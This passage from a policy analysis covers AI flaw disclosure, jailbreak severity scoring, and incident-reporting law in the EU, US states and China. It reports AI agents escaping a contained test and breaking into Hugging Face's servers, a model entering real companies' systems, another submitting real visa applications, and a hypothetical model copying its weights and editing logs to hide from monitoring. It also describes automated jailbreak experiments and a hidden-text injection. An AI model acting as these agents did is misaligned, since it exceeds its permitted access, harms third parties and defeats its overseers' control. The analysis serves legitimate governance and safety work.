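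The provider may also have changed the model since the reporter tested it, so the report needs to include the time of the test and, if possible, the model version. If the behaviour has disappeared, the cause could be a deliberate repair, an unrelated update or chance, and usually only the provider can tell which.

### Warning other developers

A jailbreak that works on one model often works on others, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with their competitors. This leaves the person who found the flaw to notify each developer. Several researchers asked the FLARE-AI team where to report flaws that affected more than one developer, and they often had to fill in several forms with much the same information.

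For ordinary software, a neutral coordinator can take over this work. Since 1988, the coordination centre CERT/CC has received reports about other organisations' products, arranged repairs among the affected suppliers and published advisories once fixes were available. Barton-Cooper and Gleave value this arrangement because no single supplier can suppress a finding indefinitely. CERT/CC has begun to handle AI vulnerabilities too. Its form allows anonymous reports about any company's products, but it covers only vulnerabilities, so the pharmacist would have to report the dangerous dose elsewhere.

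In 2025, Longpre and colleagues proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center to do similar work for all AI flaws. It would send each report to everyone who might need to act, including data suppliers, model developers, hosting sites, app makers and government agencies, and set a date for telling the public. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still asking for something very similar, plus independent grading and published statistics on how long repairs take.

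The standard report has made more progress. FLARE-AI, released in July 2026, turns one submission into a machine-readable report and sends it to the developers, agencies and databases the reporter selects, which can include CERT/CC. CERT/CC, MITRE, Hugging Face, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped to develop it, and several of the organisations involved have promised to connect their own systems. Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs. It also can't make recipients respond, so it wouldn't have helped Barton-Cooper if nobody at xAI was going to read the report.

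Developers can also share information about flaws directly with each other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has an agreement to exchange information about jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement. An agreement among large developers doesn't guarantee that a warning reaches small downstream firms like the one behind the doctors' assistant.

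Collecting flaw reports centrally is risky because a database of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to attackers. FLARE-AI stores no reports by default. A coordination centre would have to store them, at least until the repairs were finished, so it would need better security than most research projects have.

### Checking that a jailbreak did any harm

Before grading a jailbreak's severity, a provider has to find out whether it worked. Companies test too many prompts for people to read every answer, so they often use another model to judge the answers. Riegler and colleagues showed that these judgments can be badly wrong.

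Five copies of a small language model acted as a team of attackers. Each copy used its own strategy, such as role-play or disguising the request, and the team reused and recombined prompts that had worked well. Over 15 rounds, the team made 225 attacks each on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, trying to get instructions for explosives, a phishing email and help with breaking into a computer. The two target models judged each other's answers.

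The automated judges counted 60.9 per cent of the attacks on GPT-4o as successful and 40.0 per cent of those on Claude. One of the researchers then read all the answers the judges had counted as successful, looking for concrete steps that someone could use to cause harm. Of GPT-4o's 137 answers, 103 contained such steps, or 45.8 per cent of all the attacks on it, but none of Claude's 90 did. The judges had often misclassified neatly structured refusals as compliance.

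A buyer who rejected any model with a jailbreak rate above 30 per cent would have rejected both models, despite the large difference between them. The buyer also could not have corrected the judges' figures by subtracting a fixed percentage, because about a quarter of the apparent successes were false for one model and all of them were false for the other.

In the manual check, a single person read each answer once and kept no record of the individual decisions, so Riegler and colleagues also ran the answers through three automated graders that used a published scoring guide. Two of them rated 42.7 and 44.0 per cent of GPT-4o's answers as harmful, against 11.6 and 4.9 per cent of Claude's. The third also ranked GPT-4o as more harmful, but its own content filter stopped it from scoring 51 of the answers. The zero for Claude in the manual check therefore depends partly on what the reader counted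 as harmful, though the gap between the models doesn't. Both models are now out of date, so the figures are of little use for judging current products.

Automated judges are useful for sorting thousands of answers. But when a severity grade triggers a legal duty, a qualified person should have read the answers behind it and judged them against a published definition of harm. Otherwise a regulator may penalize a polite refusal as if it were a harmful answer.

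### Anthropic's severity scale for cyber jailbreaks

How urgently a provider should act on a jailbreak depends on more than whether it produced something harmful. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Anthropic published a draft severity scale in early July 2026. It is modelled on CVSS, the scoring system for software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* The scale is meant to give developers and governments common terms for discussing a jailbreak, which they lacked when the US government restricted Fable 5 in June.

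The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What raises the score | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The answers match an expert's work or make experts much faster | Existing tools already do the same, or an expert has to sort good answers from bad |
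| Breadth | One technique works for many targets and kinds of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | The model does most of the work, and the user needs little skill with language models | Turning the technique into an attack takes much effort and skill |
| Discoverability | The technique is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret |

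The assessor scores capability gain first. If the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing beyond what available tools already provide, the score is zero, the assessment ends, and the finding is graded CJS-0, however easy the jailbreak was to produce. According to Riegler and colleagues, a public tool counts in this comparison only if it can reach an equivalent result in a reasonable time, with equivalent supporting software and without extra expert help.

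Otherwise, the assessor adds up the four scores to get a provisional level. The developer may raise that level but not lower it. It might raise the level because a single answer is dangerous enough by itself, such as one that reveals a new critical vulnerability in widely used software, because it can't repair the underlying weakness soon, or because the jailbreak is worse when combined with another known flaw.

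Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used logging software that let attackers take over a server by getting it to record a specially written line of text. If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and got it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been substantial, because the attacker would have learned of a way into an enormous number of servers before anyone had a patch.

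Suppose someone uses a jailbreak to get the same answer from a model today. Log4Shell is now famous and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the level is CJS-0. The model behaves the same way in both cases, and the level differs only because the answer is now easy to get elsewhere.

The rule against lowering a level stops a developer from overriding the result of a calculation, but a new calculation at a later date can still give a lower result. A CJS level therefore needs a date beside it, unlike a basic CVSS score.

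### Where the scale is weak

Anthropic drafted the scale and would often apply it to its own models. It had told the Amazon researchers that other models could do the same as Fable 5, an argument that would lead to a capability gain of zero on this scale. The argument may well be right, but Anthropic proposed the scale soon after it had needed to make that argument.

The rule against lowering a level doesn't fully resolve this conflict of interest, because the developer can still give a low score on the first axis. Whether a jailbreak "significantly" speeds up an expert is a matter of judgement, and admitting to a critical flaw damages the developer's reputation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale but want an independent expert to hear appeals against a developer's grade. The company's leadership would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and published statistics would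 include it.

The moving baseline is harder to fix. Suppose three companies' models can each write a working attack, but only after the same jailbreak, and no tool besides these models can write it. If assessors count the other two jailbroken models as tools that attackers already have, each company's finding scores zero. Each company can truthfully say that repairing only its own model would make little difference, even though attackers would lose the ability if all three companies repaired theirs.

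Assessors could avoid this by comparing a jailbreak only with what other models do while their safeguards are working. In the example, all three findings would then score above zero. The draft's baseline includes "comparable publicly deployed resources", which could mean models with working safeguards or jailbroken ones too, so a final version should clarify this. Open-weight models would remain a problem under either reading. Once an open-weight model has the ability and somebody has removed its safeguards, attackers will have that ability permanently, and the same jailbreak of a closed model will score zero from then on.

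The baseline is still worth keeping, because without one a regulator might demand urgent repairs to stop a model from repeating what any search engine provides. But a falling score means only that one model adds less to the danger, and the total danger may be rising. A government that used the scale to decide which models to restrict would need to track both the danger each model adds and the total.

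A smaller problem with the discoverability axis is that a jailbreak can score zero because a trusted reporter is keeping it secret, even though someone else could find it. People with AI tools now find software vulnerabilities quickly, and they may find jailbreaks quickly too. Developers should therefore be cautious about delaying a repair because a jailbreak is still secret.

### Later versions and rival schemes

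The idea has since spread beyond Anthropic. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style rating system for jailbreaks in November 2026. The system grades them on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's four axes. The Forum's backing makes a common industry scale more likely, but its members are still developers grading flaws in their own products. Riegler and colleagues see who controls the definition as one of the harder questions, and an industry body doesn't resolve it.

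0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from Mozilla's bounty programme for AI flaws, gives a higher score to a jailbreak that works on more models and more companies' products, and to one that people can easily adapt. A technique that breaks ten models is therefore rated much more serious than one that breaks a single model. On Anthropic's scale, a technique's success on other models could reduce its score, if attackers can already get equivalent help from those models.

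0DIN's score is more useful for judging how many companies need a warning, and Anthropic's for judging what an attacker gains from one particular model. A coordination centre would probably want both scores.

Neither scheme suits flaws that occur without an attacker, such as the doctors' assistant omitting "not" from its summaries. Capability gain and discoverability are irrelevant here, because nobody is trying to make the assistant fail.

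Google's grading comes closer to what the firm needs. According to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Google assesses an AI flaw's impact and probability separately. The firm could do the same with its faulty summaries, but it would need a doctor to identify the dangerous mistakes and a count of the letters its customers process. The model's provider has neither, so it can't grade the flaw properly from the receptionist's report alone.

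## Reporting to European authorities

Most European reporting duties begin only after somebody has been harmed or an attack has taken place, so a provider that knows of a dangerous flaw can usually keep it from the authorities until then. Suppose a hospital letter tells a patient not to stop taking her blood thinner, but the doctors' AI assistant drops the "not" from its summary. The practice follows the summary, and she has a stroke. This is a serious incident under the AI Act, but it would have been only a flaw if a receptionist had caught the mistake in time.

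### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
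- serious harm to property or the environment

Under the Commission's 2025 draft guidance for high-risk systems, almost any misbehaviour can count as a malfunction. The examples include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and unexpected behaviour, according to the law firm Hunton. But another law firm, Taylor Wessing (2025), explains that a malfunction is reportable only when it leads to a listed harm. One of these harms is an infringement of fundamental rights, which the Commission interprets narrowly. A&O Shearman reports that an infringement must interfere significantly with people's rights on a large scale, as when a credit-scoring system excludes everyone whose name comes from a certain region. A hiring tool that wrongly rejected one applicant wouldn't meet this threshold.

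The definition doesn't specify who has to report, and in the stroke example it may be nobody. The assistant isn't high-risk, so the firm that sells it has no reporting duty under the AI Act. The company behind the underlying model has to report only if the model poses systemic risk, and the company may never hear about the patient.

### High-risk systems

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. The provider has 15 days after learning of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days if the incident has disrupted critical infrastructure or infringed people's rights across several countries. It can send an incomplete report first and add the rest later.

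The provider must then investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. This could delay a repair. Rewriting the assistant's instructions on the afternoon of the stroke, for example, might destroy the best evidence of why the "not" disappeared, so the firm would have to save a copy and notify the authorities first.

These duties were supposed to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, the law that amended the AI Act this year, postponed the high-risk rules, so in practice Article 73 will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. After that, a provider that fails to report risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins.

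### The largest general-purpose models

The reporting duty for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk is already in force. Article 55(1)(c), as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires them to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. They report to the European AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that in July 2025 only the EU and China had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI.

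The Act doesn't define "undue delay" in days. Companies that sign the Code of Practice accept fixed deadlines under its Commitment 9, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full.

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | 5 days |
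| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The first report must give the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of the model's involvement, the provider's response, and any action the provider recommends to the authorities. It must also state any of this information that the provider doesn't yet know.

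The provider must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, which broadly means taking corrective measures. Within 60 days of resolution, it must send a final report that adds an analysis of the root cause, including the inputs and outputs that led to the harm and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The provider must keep its records for at least five years.

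Signatories must also look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and tell users and downstream firms where to report problems. The firm behind the doctors' assistant would then know where to report a problem, although the Code doesn't require it to do so.

The five-day category covers cybersecurity breaches, but these aren't among the four results in Article 3(49), and the Code gives the Act's definitions priority over its own wording. Many breaches will still qualify as serious incidents under the Act. Stolen weights could be serious harm to property, and a leak of personal data may infringe data protection rules, which protect a fundamental right. But if a model broke into a company's servers and did little damage, the Code would set a deadline for a report that the Act arguably doesn't require.

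Data on near misses, in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't, belongs in a report only if it seems connected to a serious incident that has already occurred. Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Code also uses near misses when a provider identifies its risks, reviews its safety framework and updates its report on a model. The AI Office may therefore learn of a near miss from an updated model report, but no rule requires the provider to report the near miss itself promptly.

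### Companies that have not signed the Code

Meta has not signed the Code, and xAI (now SpaceXAI) signed only the safety and security chapter, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). That chapter contains Commitment 9, so xAI accepted the same deadlines as the full signatories.

A company that hasn't signed the Code must still obey Article 55 if its model poses systemic risk. It must report serious incidents without undue delay and show the Commission that its own procedures are adequate. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that such a company compare its measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. The company isn't bound by the Code's five-day limit, though meeting that limit wouldn't be enough to show that it complies. If it took three weeks to report a death, it would have to explain why it needed more than twice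 as long as competitors that follow the Code.

### Vulnerabilities that attackers are already using

The Cyber Resilience Act has a different trigger and much shorter deadlines. Since 11 September 2026, the manufacturer of a product with digital elements has had to report any vulnerability in it that attackers are actively exploiting. The Act requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the vulnerability in a system without the owner's permission. The manufacturer must send:

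1. an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the exploitation
2. a fuller notification within 72 hours
3. a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or workaround is available

The reports go through one online platform to a national computer security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The same 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines apply to severe incidents that affect a product's security, and a final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification. The reporting rules cover products that were on sale before September, although most of the Act's other duties don't start until December 2027.

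Whether these rules apply to an AI model depends on how people access it. An app that a customer installs on a phone or computer is clearly a product. If the app relies on a model that its manufacturer runs remotely, the Act also covers that remote processing, provided that the manufacturer is responsible for the software and the app needs the processing for one of its functions. A company may therefore have to report a flaw in the model behind its own desktop assistant.

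The Act probably does not cover chatbots that people use only through a browser or models that firms use only through a programming interface. EU lawmakers left such services mainly to the NIS2 Directive, a separate law on the security of important organisations.

The Act is hardest to apply to downloadable weights, because it defines software as computer code and a provider could argue that a file of billions of numbers is data. That argument is weak if the download also includes code to run the model, and regulators are unlikely to want a gap in the Act's coverage. A developer that publishes its weights for free and makes no money from them is mostly outside the Act.

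If the doctors' firm sells its assistant as an installed program, the program is a product. If a criminal then uses the email with hidden white text to get a practice's letters, the firm must send its early warning within 24 hours of having reliable evidence of the attack. The model itself may be outside the rule, because it runs on another company's servers and that company didn't build it under the firm's responsibility. This makes little difference here, because the firm's own decision to let the assistant send mail without approval is part of the vulnerability. If a security researcher had found the same weakness and shown it to the firm, the Act wouldn't require a report, because nobody had used the weakness maliciously. The firm would never have to report the dangerous paracetamol dose under this law.

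It is less clear whether the definition covers jailbreaks. Read literally, it might cover every case in which a criminal gets an app's chatbot to write malware, which could mean thousands of early warnings a week. The Act's recitals describe something narrower, where a malicious actor uses a flaw to cause a security breach that affects users or other people. Regulators would be wise to adopt that reading.

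### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how this happened. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could attack software, using a difficult set of 898 tasks and fewer safeguards than in its public products. The agents were meant to work separately and offline, but they found vulnerabilities in Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages, and used the service to message each other and reach the internet.

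Agents stuck on their tasks then searched for the answers elsewhere. From 11 July, they ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. Most already had the answers they needed but wrongly believed that the test would also check how they got them, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had gone to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, its staff linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and the company disclosed its role on 21 July.

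An attack like this belongs in the Code's five-day category. If OpenAI's reporting period started on Monday 20 July, the first report was due by Saturday 25 July, and the first update by 22 August at the latest. The first report would have been due by 22 July if the agents had seriously disrupted a power grid, by 30 July if someone had died, and by 4 August if the only result had been serious harm to property. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting rules were not yet in force.

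The reporting period would have started nine days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI later found that its monitors for models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but they weren't running on these tests. Because the period starts when a provider becomes aware of an incident, a provider that watches its models less closely gets more time. The Code requires providers to keep track of incidents, which should counteract this if the AI Office checks how they do it.

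### What OpenAI told the Commission

OpenAI did report the attack to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026). The content of the report isn't public, and accounts of the timing differ. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* quotes a complaint from Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". But a Commission official told journalists on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told the Commission about their incidents before they became public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, a repost of a news story.

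Both statements could be true, since Benifei sits in the Parliament and the notice went to the Commission. If the official was right, OpenAI gave notice by 21 July, well within the five days, but that notice may not have been a complete first report. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that by November the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission therefore can't have been getting the number of incidents from its reporting system.

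OpenAI did not file reports on two other incidents. Independent security researchers said that in May its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and tried to exploit a recently discovered vulnerability. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the researchers' other claims. Agents also took over a German-language website and used it as a message board. Hennis wrote that OpenAI had reported the second incident, but ten days later Euractiv, which had been questioning the Commission about OpenAI's filings, reported that OpenAI hadn't.

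Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly. That reading is easy to defend, at least in the case of the wiki. As Hennis himself notes, nobody died, no infrastructure failed, and a dormant site full of agents' messages is far from serious harm to property.

The AI Act also doesn't require an independent investigation. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, examined the models' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack and published their own report on the same day as OpenAI's. They could do so because OpenAI agreed to work with them. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, says such voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons but left important questions open because their scope was limited. It recommends that the law require independent investigations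 of the worst cases.

### How a similar attack could escape the duty

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The main difficulty is that an incident may involve an unreleased model. The AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development of models before they go on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

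An internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage at Hugging Face (OpenAI, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, had a smaller part. Its agents reproduced one exploit and copied private test data into a public dataset. Because GPT-5.6 Sol is on the market, the AI Office can apply the reporting duty to it. If the prototype had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that the Act didn't apply.

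The exemption for research explicitly excludes testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission could argue that it does not cover an attack on another company's servers. However, MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this exclusion applies when a model escapes from a test that was supposed to be contained. Lawmakers probably had planned trials in mind, such as a driverless car on a public road, and a provider could fairly say that it never decided to test anything on Hugging Face.

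The Code is broader, because its signatories promise to track and report incidents along the entire model lifecycle, which they acknowledge includes development before release. But a voluntary code can't extend the law to models that the law excludes. The AI Office might do better to rely on the Commission's guidelines, which treat every version a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. An internal prototype from the same run as a product on sale would arguably be covered. The AI Office would have to ask the provider which run a prototype came from.

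A future incident could also go unreported because it did too little harm. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes a Google test in which a Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies after guessing credentials that it believed were within the scope of the exercise. If a model enters a system, looks around and leaves, serious harm to property is hard to identify, even though the model's behaviour would be the same if the server belonged to a hospital.

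Lawmakers could deal with both problems by changing the definition. They could add serious cybersecurity breaches to the list of harms and state that the research exemption ends when a model acts on someone else's system without permission. Neither change would require companies to report mere flaws.

### Should providers report serious flaws before anyone is hurt?

Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies currently largely decide what to disclose when a model misbehaves, as well as when and how. GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

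OpenAI's own timeline is good evidence that near misses should be reportable. An agent first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, 46 days before the agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to Artifactory, and on 4 July their activity brought it down. None of these events caused a harm on the AI Act's list, so none was reportable. Under a five-day deadline for reporting near misses, the AI Office could have learned of the first one at the start of June.

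A legal duty to report might not have helped, though. OpenAI says an internal team saw the message board and the internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the outage in July didn't know how significant these were, so nobody in charge understood that there was anything to report. A duty would have helped only if it had made OpenAI appoint someone to collect such observations and work out what they meant. It probably would have, since large companies tend to set up a process for any duty that carries a fine.

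Another argument for early reporting is that whether a flaw causes harm often depends on luck. Booth notes that the immediate consequences at Hugging Face were limited but could have been much worse in a hospital or a power grid. European aviation law already requires airlines and pilots to report events that could have endangered an aircraft, even if it landed safely.

Harmless episodes can be informative in AI too. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form online. Between May and August, it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The government processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode. The episode would hardly count as a serious incident in Europe, but any company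 that tests agents on copies of real websites would want to know about it.

The main objection is the number of reports. Every large model has flaws, and almost any successful jailbreak "could have" contributed to a serious incident. The AI Office's safety team had 38 people in July, according to Soares. The experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. If 15 providers each sent one report every working day, the team would get about 3,750 a year and could perhaps sort through them. If they each sent 100 a day, nobody would read most of them. The US vulnerability database has already had to stop analysing every entry, even though its staff deal with flaws that are far easier to describe.

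The AI Office would also hold a collection of unrepaired flaws that attackers would want. Security specialists made the same objection to the Cyber Resilience Act in 2023. The final law limits the risk by requiring reports only of vulnerabilities that attackers already know about. A duty to report AI flaws before anyone had exploited them would lack that protection. The AI Office could reduce the danger by asking providers to describe what a jailbreak achieves and leave out the exact prompt, but it would then have to trust their account.

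Companies may also look less hard for flaws if each discovery creates legal trouble. The Code states that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", but the law firm act legal doubts this will hold in practice. GovAI suggests trying out safe harbours, which would protect companies that report early and candidly. These would help with regulators' fines, but less with the risk that an injured person uses the report to prove negligence.

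These objections are strong against a general duty to report serious flaws, but much weaker against a duty to report a short list of events, such as a model getting out of its test environment, gaining access it wasn't given, or losing its safeguards against helping with weapons across many kinds of request. Such events should be rare enough that a small office could read the reports. Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has expected its staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A company that has stopped a test for that reason already knows something serious may have happened, and writing to the AI Office within five days would add little work. But companies might then set their alerts to go off less often, so the list should describe what the model did rather than how the company responded.

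A list like this would not cover a model that drops the word "not" from one medical summary in 30, because that flaw does not involve an escape. The AI Office could do little with a report of it. The firms that have built the model into products for doctors are the ones that need to know, and a direct warning from the provider would reach them sooner than a report to the AI Office.

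## Reporting to American and Chinese authorities

A company that finds an unexploited flaw in its own model usually has no duty to tell any American authority. Three states require or will soon require reports of serious incidents, and federal rules cover a few other cases. In China, a company that discovers a vulnerability in its product has two days to tell the government, whether or not anyone has exploited it.

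### Who the state laws cover

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), says SB 53 inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027.

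All three laws apply to "frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. This threshold is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and about sixteen times what the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example needed. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has extra duties.

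These laws therefore do not cover the firm behind the doctors' assistant. Fine-tuning someone else's frontier model would not make the firm a frontier developer under SB 53 unless it used that much computation itself.

A company could also build a very capable model with less computation without having to file any reports about it. California only encourages developers to report incidents involving such models. Its Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions.

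### What counts as a critical safety incident

The three laws have the same four triggers for a report:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

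A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form from another public source.

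These thresholds produce some odd results. A developer that lost control of a model would have to report it if one person broke an arm, but not if the model did $900 million of damage without hurting anyone, unless the model had also deceived the developer. The developer of the doctors' assistant wouldn't have to file a report if the assistant dropped the word "not" from a summary and a patient had a stroke, because a bad summary is not really a loss of control. In other states, *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* found a Michigan bill with a threshold of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and a New Jersey bill with a threshold of 25 deaths.

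California decided that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Nobody was hurt, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. SB 53's author, Scott Wiener, thinks California made a mistake by adopting this narrower law after the governor vetoed his earlier bill, SB 1047. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI itself asked the state to strengthen SB 53 after the attack.

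### The trigger that needs no injury

Developers must report a model that deceives them to evade their controls if the episode shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt. Suppose a company's newest model, while managing training jobs, copies its own weights to another server and edits the logs to hide the copying from the monitoring software. The company would have to report this if it showed such a risk.

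This is the closest the state laws come to requiring reports of flaws, but several conditions limit it. The model must have deceived its developer, so lying to a user or a downstream firm isn't enough. Jailbreaks and prompt injection don't count either, because in both a person deceives the model. A coding agent that falsely claimed to have run a test might deceive its developer, but this would rarely indicate a risk of mass casualties.

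The laws also exclude deception that occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. Without this exclusion, companies might run fewer such tests. But a developer that learned from one of these tests that its model readily falsifies logs would have no duty to report that until the model did so elsewhere. If a model unexpectedly deceived its developer during a test of something else, such as its hacking skills, the developer might still have to report it.

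An earlier version of New York's RAISE bill, published by the State Senate, was much broader and covered two kinds of event that the amended law leaves out. The first was any "critical failure" of technical or administrative controls that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The second was a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request, if this gave the same kind of evidence. A jailbreak that reliably unlocked help with nerve agents could have qualified under the first, and the Hugging Face attack under the second.

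New York may still be able to extend the duty without another vote. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026), the office that administers the Act may consider additional reporting requirements that make AI safer and more transparent. A court might not let the office use this power to require reports of flaws that legislators left out.

### Deadlines, penalties and audits

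The three laws differ mainly in what happens after an incident. The table draws on SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
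| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |

If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three laws also require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

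The deadlines also start at different points. California's 15 days run from when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that is still investigating may argue that it hasn't discovered one yet. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Illinois uses nearly the same wording. A company that has strong evidence of an incident at nine on Monday morning must report it by nine on Thursday morning, even if its engineers don't yet know the cause.

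The reports can be short. California's reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer may amend the report later, but it doesn't have to explain the root cause or what it has repaired. Members of the public can also report incidents through the same confidential portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Reports are exempt from public records laws in all three states, which will publish anonymised summaries each year.

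The penalties are low for companies of this size. $1 million is 0.2 per cent of the revenue threshold for a large developer. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but only large ones face civil penalties for failing to do so.

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report any material departures from the law's rules on safety frameworks and public disclosures. The developer then publishes a redacted copy of the audit report.

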